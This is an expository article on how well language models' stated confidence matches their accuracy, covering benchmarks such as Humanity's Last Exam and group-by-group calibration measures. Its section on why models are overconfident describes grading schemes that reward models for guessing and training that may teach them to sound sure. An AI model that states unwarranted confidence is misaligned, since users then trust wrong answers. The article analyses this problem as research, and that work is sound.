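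The same model can be overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested o3 on a very hard exam and a set of simple mathematics problems. Its average confidence was 55% on the exam, where it was right 20.3% of the time, and 84% on the simple problems, where it was right 96.7% of the time. Part of the underconfidence came from the prompt. When Han and colleagues also asked o3 to explain its confidence, its average confidence on the simple problems rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, even though o3 never gave the explanation.

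Arithmetic explains some of the hard-easy effect. A model that is right 97% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 3 points, but it can be underconfident by up to 97. This doesn't explain the LifeEval result, since the models could have stated 92% instead of 80.5%.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a very hard exam of 2,500 questions written by experts in many academic fields. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Models state their confidence in each answer, and their calibration is measured by root-mean-square calibration error.

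The first two rows below come from that paper, and the rest come from Scale's leaderboard in May 2026, as listed in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article. The last column gives the calibration error each model would have had if it had always claimed 100% confidence, which is 100 minus its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
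| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a far lower calibration error than GPT-4o, but its error is almost as high as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering more questions correctly.

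On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, last annotated in September 2026, the most accurate model is 54.8% accurate and has a calibration error of 39%. The next is 46.5% accurate with a calibration error of 20%, so a model can be much better calibrated than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at about the same accuracy. Newer models are more accurate. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, so it has less room to be overconfident.

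A low calibration error on HLE does not always mean that a model can tell which of its answers are right. When Han and colleagues replaced o3's confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100, its calibration error rose from 34% to 36%. For o1, an older model, the same change lowered the error from 83% to 45%. O3 had a lower error than o1 mainly because it spread its confidences over the whole range, and its accuracy did not clearly rise with its confidence.

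The way HLE was built also exaggerates overconfidence. Its makers rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 100 wrong. On a test made up of only those 100 questions, its confidence would be 0.9 and its accuracy zero. The effect is strongest for the models used for filtering, but it also affects later models that make the same mistakes. HLE's calibration errors are therefore a poor estimate of how overconfident a model is on ordinary questions.

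Errors in the answer key can also make models look more overconfident, because a model can be marked wrong for a right answer. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as correct, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam. If their confidence did not change, their overconfidence would fall by the same amount, which is much smaller than most of the calibration errors in the table.

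### Larger models and reasoning models

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, tested 15 models on 50 private questions in each of four categories: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recall of a particular word from a well-known book, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst of the 15, behind the earlier Gemini 2.5 models.

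ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin, since its Brier score equals that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places and the Brier score also depends on accuracy.

One volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, answered the same questions and got a Brier score of 0.105. This nearly equals the best models' score, although the volunteer got fewer answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have had a baseline score of 0.143 if it had always stated 82.7% confidence. Its Brier skill score, which measures improvement over that baseline, is about 0.28. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, which gives a baseline of 0.208 and a skill score of about 0.50. (The volunteer's accuracies in the four categories average 66% instead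 of 70.5%, but using 66% hardly changes the result.) The volunteer's confidence ratings were more informative than the model's, but one person can't represent people in general.

The unknowable questions are an exception to the hard-easy effect. The stronger models usually reported 25% confidence on them, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four options, but they answered correctly much more often than that. These models were underconfident when a question was obviously hard.

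Michael and colleagues compared five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models. On LifeEval, the reasoning models scored 54.2% on average and the chat models 52.8%, where the best possible score was 56.8%. The reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models, a difference too large for accuracy to explain.

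The chat models' confidence also responded less to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose as questions became harder. A slope of 1 means confidence stays the same as the chance of success falls, and a slope of 0 means the two fall equally fast. Claude Haiku 3's slope was 0.996, and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.053.

Most of the reasoning models were also newer or larger than the chat models, so this comparison can't show that reasoning caused the difference. ConfidenceBench tested the effect more directly by running GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Some reasoning seems to help, although part of the gain may come from more accurate answers rather than better calibration.

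Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reached the opposite conclusion by testing models' forecasts of real events. The test, KalshiBench, used 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.120. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had one of 0.395 despite similar accuracy, and Nel concluded that reasoning had worsened calibration.

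GPT-5.2's ECE is probably high because the model often stated its confidence in a "no" answer, which the calculation counted as confidence in "yes". Nel had asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", whichever answer the model gave. GPT-5.2 gave a figure of at least 50% for all but one question. If these were all probabilities of "yes", it was predicting "yes" almost every time and should have been right about 40% of the time, because 40% of the outcomes were "yes". Its answers were right 65.3% of the time, so it must often have answered "no".

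Another of Nel's figures supports this reading. When GPT-5.2's confidence was above 90%, its answers were wrong 27.7% of the time, but the ECE calculation used an accuracy of 33.7% for that bin. Comparing average confidence in the chosen answer with accuracy gives a more reasonable result:

| Model | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 4.5 |
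| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7 | 64.3 | 9.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 79.4 | 67.1 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1 | 65.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7 | 65.7 | 16.0 |

All five models were still overconfident, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did best. It gave many probabilities below 50%, so it seems to have followed the instruction. Its Brier score of 0.227 was slightly better than the 0.24 it would have got by giving every event a 40% chance. GPT-5.2 no longer stood out, and Nel did not run it with less reasoning for comparison.

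In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) report an even more extreme result, an ECE of 0.726 for Kimi K2, which was right only 23.3% of the time. They compare this to the tendency of people who perform badly to overrate themselves, but faulty marking may explain it. Kimi K2's reported accuracy on one of their four-option tests was 6.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. They also report that Claude Haiku 4.5's confidences had a mean of 86 and a standard deviation of 41 points, but on a scale from 0 to 100, the largest standard deviation possible with that mean is about 35. These errors make the study weak evidence about any of its models.

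### Predicting which conjectures a model can solve

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's attempt at 100 open conjectures shows that a model's confidences can be badly wrong as probabilities and still be useful for ranking. Khaitan and colleagues asked the model for open problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, with a probability for each. On 12 August 2026 it listed the 100 conjectures, all in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. It then worked on them until 1 September, using literature searches, computation and several copies of itself in parallel.

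Khaitan and colleagues left 13 problems out of their main analysis. Eight had been solved before the model gave its probabilities, two had become too easy because their statements lacked a condition, and three had no clear true-or-false answer. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, with proofs checked by computer:

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean probability | Solved | Share solved |
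|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

The model's mean stated probability was 0.617, so if it were well calibrated it would have solved about 54 conjectures. It was overconfident in every band, so the ECE of 0.513 is about the same as the signed gap. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every conjecture a 50% chance.

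Murphy's decomposition shows where the score comes from. Calculated from the five bands, the calibration error is 0.267, the resolution is 0.010 and the outcome variance is 0.093:

0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350.

The remaining 0.001 comes from differences between probabilities within the same band. Perfect recalibration would have lowered the score to about 0.083, slightly better than the 0.093 from using the overall success rate as the predicted probability for every conjecture.

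The AUROC was 0.714, so the solved conjecture had the higher probability in about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved conjecture. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with probabilities of 0.75 or more (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%).

The ranking result is uncertain because there were only nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the AUROC of about 0.52 to 0.91. Even that interval assumes independent outcomes, but one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Including the problems that Khaitan and colleagues left out, or counting successes differently, gave AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.72.

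The request probably raised the stated probabilities. The model had to produce 100 problems with probabilities of at least 0.5, and nearly half of the 87 fell in the band just above that limit. A model that could find only 20 suitable problems might still have listed 100. The request can't account for all the overconfidence, because the model also gave high probabilities to problems it had only partly worked out. The one conjecture at 0.90 reduced to a set of inequalities that the model could not prove.

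### Why models are overconfident

One explanation is that instruction tuning removes a pressure towards calibration. The first stage of training minimises log loss, which is a proper score, so a model does best by matching its probabilities to how often each continuation appears in its training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this keeps models roughly calibrated at that stage. If simply raising or lowering the probabilities would reduce the loss, training would probably have made that change already.

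Rewarding a model for right answers does not teach it to match its probabilities to its accuracy. Suppose one option has a 60% chance of being right and the other has a 40% chance. If each right answer earns one point, always choosing the first option earns 0.6 points on average, while choosing each option in proportion to its chance earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of choosing the first option towards 1.

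Comparing models before and after tuning gives good evidence for this explanation because the two versions come from the same model, but these comparisons mostly concern letter probabilities. For stated confidence, Michael and colleagues suggest that models learn to sound sure because they are trained on people's ratings and people prefer assured replies, but their study did not test this.

Kalai and colleagues also blame the way benchmarks are graded. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers who select models for high benchmark scores will therefore favour models that guess.

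Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then gains from answering only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. Answering with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average, and answering with an 80% chance would gain 0.2.

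OpenAI's post about the paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it made nearly three times as many errors. HLE creates the same incentive to guess, since Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy and only lists calibration error beside it.

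This argument explains why models answer questions when they are unsure. It explains less well why they state high confidence in those answers, because a model could guess and still give its guess a probability of 10%.

The third explanation is that a model may only partly be able to tell hard questions from easy ones, so its confidence varies less than its accuracy. Suppose it is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, but its average confidence is 75% on the easy questions and 45% on the hard ones. It is then underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 on the hard ones. The signed gap is zero on a test with equal numbers of each, but the same model would look overconfident overall on a test with more hard questions than easy ones.

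LifeEval is the best evidence for this, because only the difficulty of its questions changes. It also helps explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench but had a calibration error of 51% on HLE. The three explanations are compatible. Tuning may raise a model's confidence on all questions, while the model's limited ability to recognise difficulty makes its overconfidence greatest on the hardest ones.

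### What people infer from a model's wording

Most chatbot users judge how likely an answer is to be right from the way it is written, and never ask for the model's confidence as a percentage. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied these judgements in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). They showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5 and other models, but not the models' own confidence, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

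People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, but the answers were no more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations to match the model's confidence, using phrases such as "I am not sure" when it was low and "I am sure" when it was high. People's estimates of the model's accuracy became closer to its actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model with useful confidence scores can therefore still mislead users if it words all its answers with equal assurance.

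## Measuring calibration group by group

A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for particular groups. To check for this, an evaluator divides the graded answers into groups and measures calibration in each. The result depends on how the evaluator forms the groups and which summary of the group figures they report.

### What a group can be

The groups can be the people a text is about. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) took 2,364 medical exam questions about adult patients and added a sentence to each giving the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. Nothing else changed, so comparing the versions shows how that sentence affects a model's accuracy and confidence. This grouping tests whether a doctor can rely on the model's confidence equally for different patients.

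The groups can also be the people asking the questions. An evaluator might want to know whether a model's confidence is as reliable for older users as for younger ones. This requires questions written by people from each group, or messages in which users say who they are. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) instead describes an experiment in which researchers told models to play people of various races, genders and ages. A change in confidence there shows how a model portrays such people, not how reliable its confidence would be for users like them.

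A third option is to group answers by language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compares 16 African languages with English, mostly using translated questions. Translation may make a question harder for a model, so a gap between languages has more possible causes than a gap between two versions of one English sentence.

Finally, an evaluator can group answers by what the model answered. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) compares sentences in which a model preferred a male pronoun with those in which it preferred a female one, to see whether the model's confidence is as accurate when it chooses "she" as when it chooses "he". Because these groups depend on the model's answers, two models tested on the same sentences can have different groups.

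One answer can belong to several groups. If a man asks in Swahili about his wife's chest pain, the answer belongs to the groups for female patients, male users and Swahili. A model might be calibrated for male and female patients but not for male and female users, so anyone reporting "calibration by gender" needs to specify whether they mean the patient's gender or the user's.

Calibration can also be measured across groups of questions. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that a model that is perfectly calibrated overall could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. They formed groups by clustering similar questions and by asking a model yes-or-no questions about each one. This is useful when nobody has recorded who the users are.

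### Calibration within each group

Within-group calibration applies the earlier definition to each group separately:

P(correct | confidence = p, group = g) = p, for every p and every group g.

The evaluator can measure how far a model is from this by computing the signed gap and the expected calibration error (ECE) for each group.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives signed gaps for a classifier that made predictions from survey data. It was overconfident in every group defined by ethnicity and education, by between 1.7 and 11.6 percentage points. Three of the groups were:

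| Group | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or other, some college | 0.561 | 0.544 | 0.017 |
| White non-Hispanic, college degree or more | 0.564 | 0.502 | 0.062 |
| Black non-Hispanic, some college | 0.560 | 0.482 | 0.078 |

The classifier's average confidence was almost the same in all three groups, so the gaps differ almost entirely because its accuracy differed. Someone who saw only the last column might wrongly think it was more confident about some groups than others.

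A signed gap of zero in every group is a weaker condition than within-group calibration, because overconfidence at one confidence level can cancel underconfidence at another, as it can in the pooled answers. It is therefore best to report each group's ECE along with its signed gap. Detommaso and colleagues call the weaker condition group-conditional unbiasedness, and other researchers call it multiaccuracy.

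### How summaries hide harm

Evaluators can easily report every figure for two groups, but for 17 languages or dozens of patient descriptions they usually want a single number. The most obvious ways to calculate one can miss a serious problem.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers about group A and 100 about group B, all with confidence 0.8. It is right on 90 of the answers about group A and 70 of those about group B.

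| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE | \|0.8 − 160/200\| | 0 |
| Signed gap, group A | 0.8 − 0.9 | −0.10 |
| Signed gap, group B | 0.8 − 0.7 | +0.10 |
| ECE, group A | \|−0.10\| | 0.10 |
| ECE, group B | \|+0.10\| | 0.10 |
| Difference between group ECEs | 0.10 − 0.10 | 0 |
| Average of group ECEs | (0.10 + 0.10)/2 | 0.10 |
| ECE of the worst group | larger of 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 |
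| Difference between signed gaps | 0.10 − (−0.10) | 0.20 |

The model is underconfident in its answers about group A and overconfident in those about group B, even though the pooled ECE makes it look perfectly calibrated and the difference between group ECEs makes it look equally calibrated for both. A clinic that accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would accept more wrong answers about group B than it expected, as in the earlier Swahili example. If it raised the threshold to 0.85, a nurse would have to check every answer about group A, even though 90% are right.

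The average and the worst-group figure show that the model is miscalibrated, but only the signed gaps show that it is overconfident for one group and underconfident for the other. The difference between those gaps is the only summary in the table that shows how much the model's calibration differs between the two groups.

The difference in calibration between groups can be small even when calibration is poor in all of them. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3 was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language, including English. Aya could look fairer if judged only by the difference between languages, even though its confidence was unreliable in all of them. Evaluators therefore need to report the level of calibration error as well as the difference.

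An average across groups depends on how much weight each group gets. Weighting groups equally makes a language with 20 answers count as much as one with 2,000, while weighting answers equally lets the largest group dominate. Reporting the worst group's ECE avoids this choice, but the worst group tends to be small because ECE is biased upwards in small samples.

### Overlapping groups and multicalibration

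Checking a few broad groups can miss smaller groups inside them. Suppose a model gives 400 answers with confidence 0.8, 100 in each cell of this table, which shows how many are correct:

| | About men | About women |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 90 | 70 |
| In Swahili | 70 | 90 |

The model is right on 160 of 200 answers in each language and 160 of 200 about each gender. It is calibrated for English, Swahili, men and women, but its confidence is 10 percentage points off for every combination of language and gender, so an evaluator who checked the two separately would miss the error.

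Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to deal with this problem. In their example, a lender predicts whether people will repay a loan. Repayment is unlikely on average in one community, and the lender gives everyone there the same low probability. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community, but people there who would probably repay still can't get a loan.

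To remedy this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require approximate calibration in every group in a large collection, where groups may overlap. The collection can't include every conceivable group, because that would require perfect predictions. After the outcomes are known, someone can always find a set of people who did better than predicted, and these people may just have been lucky. The collection therefore includes only groups that a specified kind of calculation could pick out from the data beforehand, such as those defined by all combinations of four recorded attributes.

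Multicalibration error measures how far a model is from this standard. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines it as the largest ECE of any group after weighting by the group's size. For each group, the evaluator computes

Σ over p of (share of all answers that are in the group and have confidence p) × |p − accuracy of those answers|

and takes the largest result. In the example with groups A and B, each group has half the answers and an ECE of 0.10, so the multicalibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. This is half the error that either group experiences.

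Papers use the name for other quantities too. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, give a general formula that covers several of them:

multicalibration error = largest value of |average of c × w × (outcome − confidence)|.

Here c is 1 for answers in the group being tested and 0 for the others, and w is a weight that depends only on confidence. The evaluator tries every group and every allowed w. If w can be +1 or −1 at each confidence level, the formula adds up the errors at all levels, as in the definition above. If w picks out one bin at a time, the formula gives only the largest error in a single bin. Suppose a group has half the answers, spread evenly over ten bins, and the model's confidence in them is 0.10 too high in each bin. The first choice of w gives 0.05 and the second gives 0.005, so figures from different papers may not be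 comparable.

### How much a small group should count

Because groups are weighted by size, a small group can be badly miscalibrated without affecting the multicalibration error. Under Detommaso and colleagues' definition, a group's squared calibration error must be below α divided by the group's share of the answers. With α = 0.001, the root-mean-square calibration error can be up to about 0.045 for a group with half the answers and about 0.32 for a group with 1% of them.

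In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise. They sort a group's answers by confidence and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence. The distance between the total's highest and lowest points, divided by the number of answers, is the largest net error over any range of confidences, and calculating it doesn't require bins. They then divide this error by the chance variation expected in a calibrated group of that size, which in effect weights each group roughly in proportion to the square root of its size.

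Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, each with confidence 0.8. It is underconfident by 2 percentage points on the 9,900 English answers and overconfident by 30 points on the 100 Swahili answers.

| Weighting | English | Swahili | Maximum comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (each group's own error) | 0.020 | 0.300 | Swahili |
| Square root of the group's share | 0.020 | 0.030 | Swahili |
| The group's share | 0.020 | 0.003 | English |

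English has the largest error after weighting by share, even though the error for Swahili speakers is 15 times as large before weighting. Weighting by the square root of share makes the Swahili error the largest, but reduces it to only 0.030.

Guy and colleagues argue that some such weighting is necessary because evaluators are encouraged to include every group they can think of, and among hundreds of small groups, the largest unweighted error is usually noise. The unweighted version was noisy in this way in their experiments. That is a good reason to weight groups when searching through hundreds of them. It is less relevant when the evaluator has chosen a few groups in advance because people in them might be harmed, since poor calibration matters to a Swahili speaker however few other people ask in Swahili. For those groups, each group's own signed gap and ECE, reported with the number of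 answers and a confidence interval, are easier to interpret.

Share weighting also hides which group is worse calibrated when there are only two groups and the model is calibrated overall. The two weighted errors at each confidence level must then cancel, so they are equal in size. In the earlier example with 800 English and 200 Swahili medical answers, the weighted errors are 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02 for English and 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 for Swahili. The multicalibration error is therefore 0.02.

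### Coverage at the same error rate

Another way to compare groups is to measure the share of questions a model can answer in each without exceeding a set error rate. Grimbly does this across languages, using the model's English error rate as the limit. The model answers the questions it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person. Grimbly calls the largest share it can answer within the limit "coverage-to-match-risk".

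For example, suppose a model gets 20% of English questions wrong and 45 of 100 Swahili questions wrong. Of the 40 Swahili answers it is most confident about, 8 are wrong, which is also 20%. If accepting any more answers would raise the error rate above 20%, the model's coverage in Swahili is 0.40, and a person would have to handle the other 60 questions.

This figure depends on accuracy and ranking but not on calibration, so it complements ECE. If the model's Swahili confidences all fell by a tenth, their order would stay the same and so would the coverage.

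The measure has limits. The evaluator finds the best threshold using the same answers they score, so the result shows what would have been possible in hindsight. In practice, someone would have to choose the threshold using earlier questions. Coverage is also relative to English, so a model that is equally unreliable in English and the other language gets a perfect score of 1.

### Gender-ECE

Sabir and colleagues designed Gender-ECE to compare a model's calibration when it prefers male pronouns with its calibration when it prefers female ones. They gave models sentences about people at work and read the probabilities of the male and female pronouns where the pronoun appears. For example, a sentence might mention a lawyer and end with "the legal case was won by him" or "the legal case was won by her". The pronoun the model prefers counts as its prediction, and the probability of that pronoun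 counts as its confidence.

Marking a prediction as right or wrong requires a correct pronoun for each sentence. Three people and one expert judged which version of each sentence fitted a gender stereotype, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches the majority's choice.

Gender-ECE is the plain average of two ECEs:

Gender-ECE = ½ × (ECE when the model predicts a male pronoun + ECE when it predicts a female pronoun).

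The experiment used three datasets. GenderLex has 838 distinct sentences with the pronoun at the end, so the model has read the whole sentence before choosing. The part of WinoBias that they used has 771 distinct sentences with the pronoun in the middle, and they replaced one of the two occupations in each with "person". Winogender has 720 template sentences. Sabir and colleagues tested six open-weight models on all three. The results for GenderLex were:

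| Model | Pooled ECE | ECE, male | ECE, female | Gender-ECE | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.076 | 0.715 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.085 | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.090 | 0.686 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.106 | 0.052 | 0.162 | 0.107 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.111 | 0.727 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.161 | 0.081 | 0.217 | 0.149 | 0.605 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.327 | 0.330 | 0.204 | 0.267 | 0.617 |

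Gemma-2-9B had the highest Gender-ECE on all three datasets, with 0.297 on WinoBias and 0.396 on Winogender. GPT-J-6B, the oldest model, had the lowest on GenderLex and Winogender.

Gender-ECE averages the calibration errors for male and female pronouns, so it doesn't measure the difference between them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have almost the same score, 0.111 and 0.107, but Llama's two errors differ by only 0.003, while Qwen's differ by 0.110. Sabir and colleagues report the two errors separately and discuss the gap, so the problem arises only if someone quotes the combined score alone. But the separate errors have no sign, so they don't show whether a model was overconfident for one pronoun and underconfident for the other.

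Equal weighting is also a problem when a model rarely predicts one of the pronouns. On WinoBias, Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.438 for male pronouns, 0.156 for female pronouns and 0.429 overall. If all three figures used the same bins, the overall ECE can't be higher than the average of the male and female ECEs weighted by group size, so at least about 96% of the model's predictions must have been male pronouns. The female ECE comes from fewer than 30 sentences but has half the weight in the Gender-ECE.

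This also weakens a comparison between model sizes. Sabir and colleagues report that the ECE for female pronouns was 144% higher in Gemma-2-27B (0.381) than in the smaller Gemma-2-9B (0.156). By the same arithmetic, most of the larger model's predictions were female. The comparison is therefore between fewer than 30 sentences for the smaller model and several hundred for the larger one, and the two "female" groups contain largely different sentences.

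#### Grouping by prediction or by label

Sabir and colleagues could instead have grouped the sentences by the pronoun that the annotators chose. They did this in one part of the study, and for Gemma-2-9B on WinoBias it reversed the result:

| Sentences grouped by | ECE, male | ECE, female |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun the model predicted | 0.438 | 0.156 |
| Pronoun the annotators chose | 0.067 | 0.895 |

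The model chose male pronouns almost every time, with high confidence, which explains both rows. About half of these choices matched the annotators', so its confidence in male predictions was far too high. When the sentences are grouped by the annotators' choice, the model was right on nearly all the "male" sentences and wrong on nearly all the "female" ones.

Sabir and colleagues explain that the two groupings detect different mistakes. Grouping by prediction compares confidence with precision, the share of "she" predictions that are correct. Grouping by label compares confidence with recall, the share of "she" sentences for which the model predicts "she". They suggest grouping by label when the main worry is overlooking one gender.

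Grouping by prediction is better for measuring calibration than grouping by label, because the label contains information that the model did not have when it gave its confidence. Suppose a model predicts "he" with confidence 0.7 for 100 sentences and is right on 70, so it is perfectly calibrated. Grouping by label still gives ECEs of 0.30 and 0.70, because the model's accuracy is 100% on the 70 "he" sentences and zero on the 30 "she" sentences. For the same reason, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exclude groups that can be identified only after the outcome is known.

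Sabir and colleagues' conclusion that most models are less well calibrated for female pronouns depends on grouping examples by label. When they grouped by prediction, calibration error was higher for female pronouns in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, which is close to an even split. But grouping by prediction doesn't show how rarely Gemma-2-9B predicted female pronouns, so evaluators who group this way should also report how often the model gave each answer.

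They also averaged within bins because they consider errors for single answers noisier and harder to interpret. MacroCE instead scores each answer separately.

#### What a "correct" pronoun means

The sentences with a lawyer or a nurse usually don't indicate the person's gender, so the "correct" pronoun is the stereotypical one. A low Gender-ECE means the model's confidence matches how often it agrees with the annotators' stereotypes. The annotators often disagreed about GenderLex, with an average kappa of 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

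Models that behave very differently can therefore both have a low ECE. A strongly biased model that follows the stereotype 95% of the time with confidence 0.95 has an ECE of zero. A model with no preference between pronouns gives each one a probability of 0.5 and matches the stereotype about half the time, so its ECE is also about zero.

Correcting a model's confidence scores can make its choices more stereotypical. When Sabir and colleagues fitted a correction on half of WinoBias and tested it on the other half, ECE fell by about two thirds. Agreement with the annotators rose from 69.2% to 76.9% for GPT-J-6B and from 61.1% to 76.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. By the study's definitions, the models became better calibrated and more accurate, but their choices also matched gender stereotypes more often.

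Sabir and colleagues say that good calibration does not guarantee less bias, and they recommend using other fairness measures alongside theirs. Their abstract is less careful when it presents the work as a "fairness-aware evaluation". The method would be more informative about fairness if it used sentences where the text makes clear who the pronoun refers to, because the answer scored as correct would then be the right one.

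### UCerF

Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, use sentences of that kind. Their measure, UCerF, compares a model's behaviour on two versions of a sentence that differ only in the pronoun. For example, a physician compliments a nurse "on her thoroughness" in one version and "on his thoroughness" in the other. The model has to identify who the pronoun refers to, which is the nurse in both versions.

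The calculation starts with how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits, and it can be read as the effective number of answers the model is choosing between. With k possible answers,

certainty = (k − perplexity)/(k − 1).

Certainty is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one answer and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly across the possible answers. It is not the probability that the model is correct. For example, with two possible answers and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the perplexity is 1.38 and the certainty is 0.62.

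Each answer then gets a "desirability" D, which equals the certainty if the answer is correct and minus the certainty if it is wrong. For a pair of sentences A and B,

UCerF = 1 − ½ × |D(A) − D(B)|.

The score for a model is the average over all pairs, and 1 is the fairest possible. A few cases show how it works:

| Sentence A | Sentence B | UCerF |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, certainty 0.9 | Correct, certainty 0.9 | 1 |
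| Correct, certainty 0.9 | Correct, certainty 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Correct, certainty 0.9 | Wrong, certainty 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, certainty 0.9 | Wrong, certainty 0.9 | 1 |

Many fairness measures count only right and wrong answers. One of these, equalized odds, compares error rates between groups, so it finds no difference in the second row. Wang and colleagues argue that the difference matters because chatbots usually pick their words at random according to the probabilities, so a model that barely favors the right answer about the male nurse will sometimes give the wrong one. When they gave Falcon-40B the sentence about thoroughness with "her", it put 83.0% on "nurse" and 1.7% on "physician". With "his", it put 38.6% on "nurse" and 37.1% on "physician". It was correct both times, but UCerF for the pair was only 0.552.

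#### The SynthBias dataset

Wang and colleagues considered WinoBias too small and repetitive for current models, so they built a larger dataset called SynthBias. They used US labour statistics for 40 occupations to pair those held mostly by men with those held mostly by women, and had GPT-4o write at least ten sentences for each pair. After automatic filtering, human annotators judged whether each of 20,178 sentences made sense and which of the two people the pronoun could refer to.

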